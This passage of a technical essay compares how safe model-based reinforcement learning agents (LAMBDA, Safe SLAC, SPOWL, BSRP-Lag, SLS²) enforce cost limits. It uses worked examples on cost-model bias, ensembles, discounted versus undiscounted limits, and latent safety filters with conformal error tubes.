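Imagined cost is available sooner than real cost. LAMBDA updates its multiplier 100 times for every real episode, so if an update changes the policy to cut across a hazard, the multiplier can start rising before the robot tries it. Safe SLAC uses real cost because its critic was too biased, so its multiplier can respond only after the robot has entered the hazard. This is a good reason to use imagined cost when an agent is supposed to have fewer accidents while it learns, provided the model is accurate.

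Averaging a critic's predictions over replayed data can misestimate the current policy's cost even if each prediction is accurate. Suppose half the states in SPOWL's buffer come from early, reckless episodes and have a predicted future cost of 0.35, while the other half come from recent episodes and have a predicted cost of 0.05. The average is 0.2, twice SPOWL's limit, so the multiplier rises. But if the current policy no longer reaches the dangerous states, its cost is 0.05, half the limit. LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag share this problem because their imagined rollouts also start from replayed states.

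Estimates can therefore err in both directions. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues argue that constrained methods that rely on cost estimates lead to solutions that are either too aggressive or too conservative.

### A cost model that misses one violation in five

Suppose a cost model detects a share $q$ of unsafe steps and raises no false alarms. If the true cost of an episode is $C$, the model predicts $qC$. A multiplier that follows this prediction rises while $qC$ is above the limit $d$ and falls while it is below, so it settles where

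$$qC = d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \frac{d}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.8$ and a limit of 25, the true cost settles at 31.25. The predicted cost is 25, so the agent appears to meet its constraint.

False alarms have the opposite effect from missed unsafe steps. If the model flags a share $q$ of the $C$ unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode and a share $f$ of the safe ones, the predicted cost is $qC + f(1000 - C)$. With $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.001$, the same cost model is too lenient under a limit of 25, where the true cost settles at about 30, and too strict under a limit of 2, where it settles at 1.25.

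Updating the multiplier from real cost corrects this kind of error. In the earlier example, the robot's policy is a single speed $x$, with reward $20x - x^2$ and cost $5x$. Suppose its model predicts a cost of only $4x$. If the multiplier is updated from the predicted cost, the speed settles at 6.25 and the true cost at 31.25. If it is updated from the cost of real episodes, the speed settles at 5 and the true cost at the limit of 25. The model still understates how much cost each unit of speed adds, but the multiplier compensates exactly by rising to 2.5, instead of the 2 it would reach with an accurate model.

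### The right total from the wrong hazards

The compensation is exact only because the model underestimates all costs by the same proportion. Suppose instead that the robot drives at speed $x$ near hazards and speed $y$ near vases. Its reward is $20x - x^2 + 20y - y^2$, its true cost is $2.5x + 2.5y$, and its limit is 25. The model detects every hazard but only one vase collision in five, so it predicts a cost of $2.5x + 0.5y$. Training then settles as follows:

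| | Perfect model | Faulty model, real cost sets the multiplier | Faulty model, imagined cost sets the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 4 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Speed near hazards | 5 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Speed near vases | 5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Cost from hazards | 12.5 | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| Cost from vases | 12.5 | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| Total true cost | 25 | 25 | 44.2 |
| Reward | 150 | 128 | 196 |

When the multiplier is updated from real cost, the robot meets its cost limit, but it moves slowly past the hazards and quickly among the vases. It breaks more vases and earns less reward than it would with a perfect model, because the multiplier scales the model's cost gradient, which hardly depends on vases. If the model missed vases completely, no multiplier, however large, would slow the robot near them.

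The model also becomes less accurate for the policy it trains. When the robot drives equally fast in both places, the model detects 60 percent of violations. After training with real cost, it detects 33 percent, because most of the remaining violations are the kind it misses.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, a problem As and colleagues describe as a policy overfitting to its model.

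This can happen even if the model has no overall bias. Suppose a planner compares 500 action sequences, all with a true cost of 30, and the model's prediction errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Every sequence exceeds the limit of 25, but about 79 appear to meet it, and the lowest predicted cost is around 15. If the planner accepts only sequences that appear safe, it will select from those whose cost the model has underestimated.

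A policy trained by gradients can drift into the same errors, because its updates reduce the predicted cost whether the action is actually safer or the model is wrong about it. This can happen many times between real episodes, since LAMBDA trains on about 12 million imagined steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps.

Real experience eventually corrects many of these errors, but only after the agent has accidents, and unsafe examples become a smaller share of the data as the agent improves. For this reason, As and colleagues gave unsafe steps more weight when they trained LAMBDA's cost head.

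### What ensembles can correct

Several models or critics can catch an error that only one of them makes. Take the sequences with a true cost of 30 again, together with some safe ones whose true cost is 20. If five models make independent errors of the same size as before, the share of sequences that appear to meet the limit of 25 depends on how the agent combines the predictions:

| Cost estimate | Unsafe sequences accepted | Safe sequences accepted |
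|---|---|---|
| One model | 16% | 84% |
| Average of five | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Highest of five | 0.01% | 42% |

When errors are independent, averaging the estimates works well, while taking the highest one rejects more than half of the safe sequences. This fits SPOWL's mixed results with pessimism, though in LAMBDA's ablation the version that used averages failed to learn PointButton1.

Averaging does nothing about an error that all the models share, whereas pessimism can partly offset it. Suppose the models' cost estimates average 80 percent of the true cost. The effect of taking the highest of five then depends on how much they disagree:

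| Standard deviation between models, as a share of true cost | True cost at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 |
| 0.1 | 27.3 |
| 0.17 | 25.1 |
| 0.3 | 21.8 |

Pessimism corrects the bias only if the models happen to disagree by about the right amount. LAMBDA's five models, which share a training run, may disagree too little about objects the robot has never hit.

### Discounted predictions and undiscounted limits

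Even with perfect predictions, an agent applies the wrong limit if it compares a critic's discounted sum with a limit on the undiscounted episode total. If every decision has an expected cost of $c$, the long-run discounted sum is $c/(1-\gamma)$, while an episode of $N$ decisions costs $Nc$. The equivalent limit for the critic is therefore

$$d_{\text{critic}} = \frac{d}{N(1-\gamma)}.$$

LAMBDA uses a cost discount factor of 0.995 and repeats each action for two simulator steps, so a 1,000-step episode has 500 decisions. If each decision has an average cost of $c$, the discounted sum is $200c$ and the episode total is $500c$. A limit of 25 per episode should therefore become a limit of 10 for the critic. Without this conversion, the constraint would allow $c = 0.125$, or 62.5 unsafe steps per episode.

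These errors multiply. If the cost model also missed one violation in five, the true cost would settle at about 78.

The agents handle the conversion differently. The last column gives the real cost that their published formulas allow, assuming a steady cost and accurate predictions:

| Agent | Quantity compared with the limit | Limit | Real cost allowed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC | Real episode cost | 25 | 25 |
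| OSRP-Lag | Real episode cost | 2 | 2 |
| LAMBDA | Average discounted imagined cost | 25 | 62.5 |
| SPOWL | Average discounted cost from critics | 0.1 | 1 |
| BSRP-Lag | Sum of 15 discounted cost returns | 2 | 0.1 |

Safe SLAC and OSRP-Lag need no conversion for the multiplier. Their critics predict discounted cost, but this mostly changes the scale of the penalty, which the multiplier adjusts for. OSRP-Lag's planner separately scales its 15-step costs up to a full episode. MBPPO-Lagrangian also converts its limit, using the factor $\beta$. Latyshev and colleagues compare SPOWL's limit directly with the discounted prediction, but they chose a limit of 0.1 for this comparison instead of reusing 25.

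The LAMBDA paper doesn't mention converting the cost limit, but LAMBDA's final costs on the six tasks were between 9 and 23, well below the 62.5 that an unconverted limit would allow. Pessimism alone would have to inflate the predicted costs about three to seven times to explain this, so the code may well convert the limit. The paper is also inconsistent, because one of its algorithms adds up the 15 cost estimates that the formula averages. Using the sum would reduce the allowed cost to about 4, which doesn't match the results either.

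As and colleagues recommend tuning the discount factor for cost when applying LAMBDA to other safety tasks. If the code doesn't convert the limit, this tuning also changes how much real cost the agent may incur. Raising the discount factor from 0.995 to 0.998 would lower the allowed cost from 62.5 to 25, even though the stated limit would stay the same.

BSRP-Lag has the opposite mismatch. Huang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they sum the cost returns at all 15 steps of a rollout because this brought the policy closer to zero cost than averaging did. At a discount factor of 0.997, each return is about $333c$, so the sum is $5000c$. With 250 decisions per episode, a limit of 2 then allows only one unsafe step every ten episodes.

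This affects the comparison in which BSRP-Lag had 94.3 percent lower cost than LAMBDA. Both agents had a stated limit of 2, but with the same action repeat, LAMBDA's formula would allow 2.5 unsafe steps per episode. BSRP-Lag's effective limit was 0.1, which is about 25 times stricter, or 20 times if LAMBDA's code converts the limit correctly. Some of the difference in final cost probably comes from this stricter limit rather than a better world model. Running LAMBDA with an effective limit of 0.1 would show how much.

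### A price on accidents or a check on each action

Even with correct units and an accurate model, a limit on expected cost does not protect individual steps. A policy can satisfy the limit on average and still exceed it in some episodes. If the multiplier is 4 and a collision has a cost of 1, the penalty for a collision is 4, so the agent would still gain from an action that earns 5 extra reward and is certain to cause one.

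In principle, a cost limit of zero prohibits unsafe steps. Costs can't be negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the agent almost surely never takes an unsafe step. In practice, Lagrangian agents often train unstably with this limit.

A safety filter instead checks each action before the robot executes it. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, explain that classical filters need a known state, known dynamics and a hand-written description of failure. Latent safety filters replace these with a world model and a learned safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive in safe latent states and negative in unsafe ones. One common kind, based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, learns the value

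$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z), \; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big) \Big\},$$

where $f$ predicts the next latent state. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it does its best to stay safe. Suppose a robot is still clear of a vase, with a margin of 0.5, but is moving too fast to stop, so that even its best action leads to a margin of −0.2. Then $V$ is −0.2. The filter should have intervened earlier, while some action still kept $V$ positive. It lets the task policy's action through if the next state has a positive value, and otherwise substitutes a safer action.

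The value here depends on the worst moment rather than a sum, so a long safe stretch can't offset a collision. But $\ell$ and $f$ are learned, so the filter can miss the same hazards as a cost model. For example, Kim and colleagues' filter left the wax on the hotplate when it had only colour images.

### SLS²: planning with a margin for model error

Nath and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, developed SLS² to include the world model's own errors in the safety check. It has no Lagrange multiplier and learns from recorded images, without exploring:

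1. Train an encoder and a latent dynamics model on the recordings. The latent state includes recent changes in the image features, so that it captures motion.
2. Train a small network, the constraint checker, to distinguish safe latent states from unsafe ones.
3. Measure the dynamics model's errors on recordings that it didn't train on, and use them to set an error bound for each prediction.
4. At each real step, plan a trajectory together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it.
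5. Calculate a tube around the trajectory, meaning all the latent states that errors within the bound could lead to.
6. Accept the plan only if the whole tube passes the checker and stays in the region that the recordings cover.

The error bound comes from conformal prediction. If the designers allow a failure probability $\delta$ over a plan of $T$ steps, each step gets $\delta/T$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 20$, the bound must cover 99.5 percent of errors, which takes at least 199 held-out transitions. With fewer transitions, the bound is infinite.

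A planner that must stay within the recorded region can't choose a route only because the model is wrong about unfamiliar states, but it can still exploit the model's errors about familiar ones.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 35 random starts and goals for each. In Reacher, an arm had to respect a limit on a joint angle. In Cube, a gripper had to stay below 9 cm while it carried a cube, and in Rope, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the share of safe trials, with the share that were both safe and successful in parentheses:

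| Task | SLS² | Same planner and checker, no tubes | Latent safety filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% (100%) | 100% (97%) | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) |
| Cube | 94% (94%) | 31% (28%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Rope | 100% (89%) | 69% (61%) | 37% (37%) | 54% (54%) |

The tubes made the planner much safer on Cube and Rope. Without them, the planner used the same world model and checker but treated the predictions as exact, and it broke the constraint in many trials. Requiring the planner to stay within the recorded region had a smaller effect on safety. Removing this requirement from the planner without tubes lowered the safety rate on Cube from 31 to 25 percent but raised it on Rope from 69 to 78 percent.

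The filter did worse on Rope than no constraint because its value function failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. These results don't show that latent filters generally fail, since they come from the developers of the competing method and filters have worked in other experiments. A perfect safety rate over 35 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8 percent.

### What the SLS² guarantee covers

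Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays inside the tube for a whole plan with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The proof assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, or roughly, that they behave like further draws from the same source. But a planner chooses its own actions and may favour those with unusual errors. Collecting calibration data from varied random starts and goals makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also relies on a controller that is robust for a linear approximation of the dynamics around the plan.

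The theorem covers the tube but not the checker, which can classify an unsafe state as safe. The checker's threshold is set so that only about a fraction $\delta$ of unsafe images should pass. Its training images are safe and unsafe scenes rendered in a simulator and labelled using the known constraint. This avoids real accidents but requires knowing the hazard in advance and being able to simulate it.

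The guarantee also covers only one plan, not a robot's whole working life. In the example with $\delta = 0.1$ and 20 steps, the error bound may fail on 0.5 percent of steps, or an average of five in every 1,000. Over a long run, then, the guarantee too limits only the average rate of failures, though a failed bound needn't cause a collision.

Each decision took 0.36 seconds on Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds on Rope, on a high-end graphics card. Most of that time went into planning, since the version without tubes took almost as long. The robot can therefore make only about two or three decisions per second. The safety constraints also reduced performance on Rope, where SLS² reached the goal in 89 percent of trials and the unconstrained planner reached it in every trial. The tests on real robot arms used the planner without its safety constraints.

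SLS² trains its encoder, measures the errors once and then keeps the model fixed. Its error bound and checker, like the calibrated threshold in the rice-pouring experiment, would be hard to maintain in an agent that is still learning, because each update to the world model can invalidate them.
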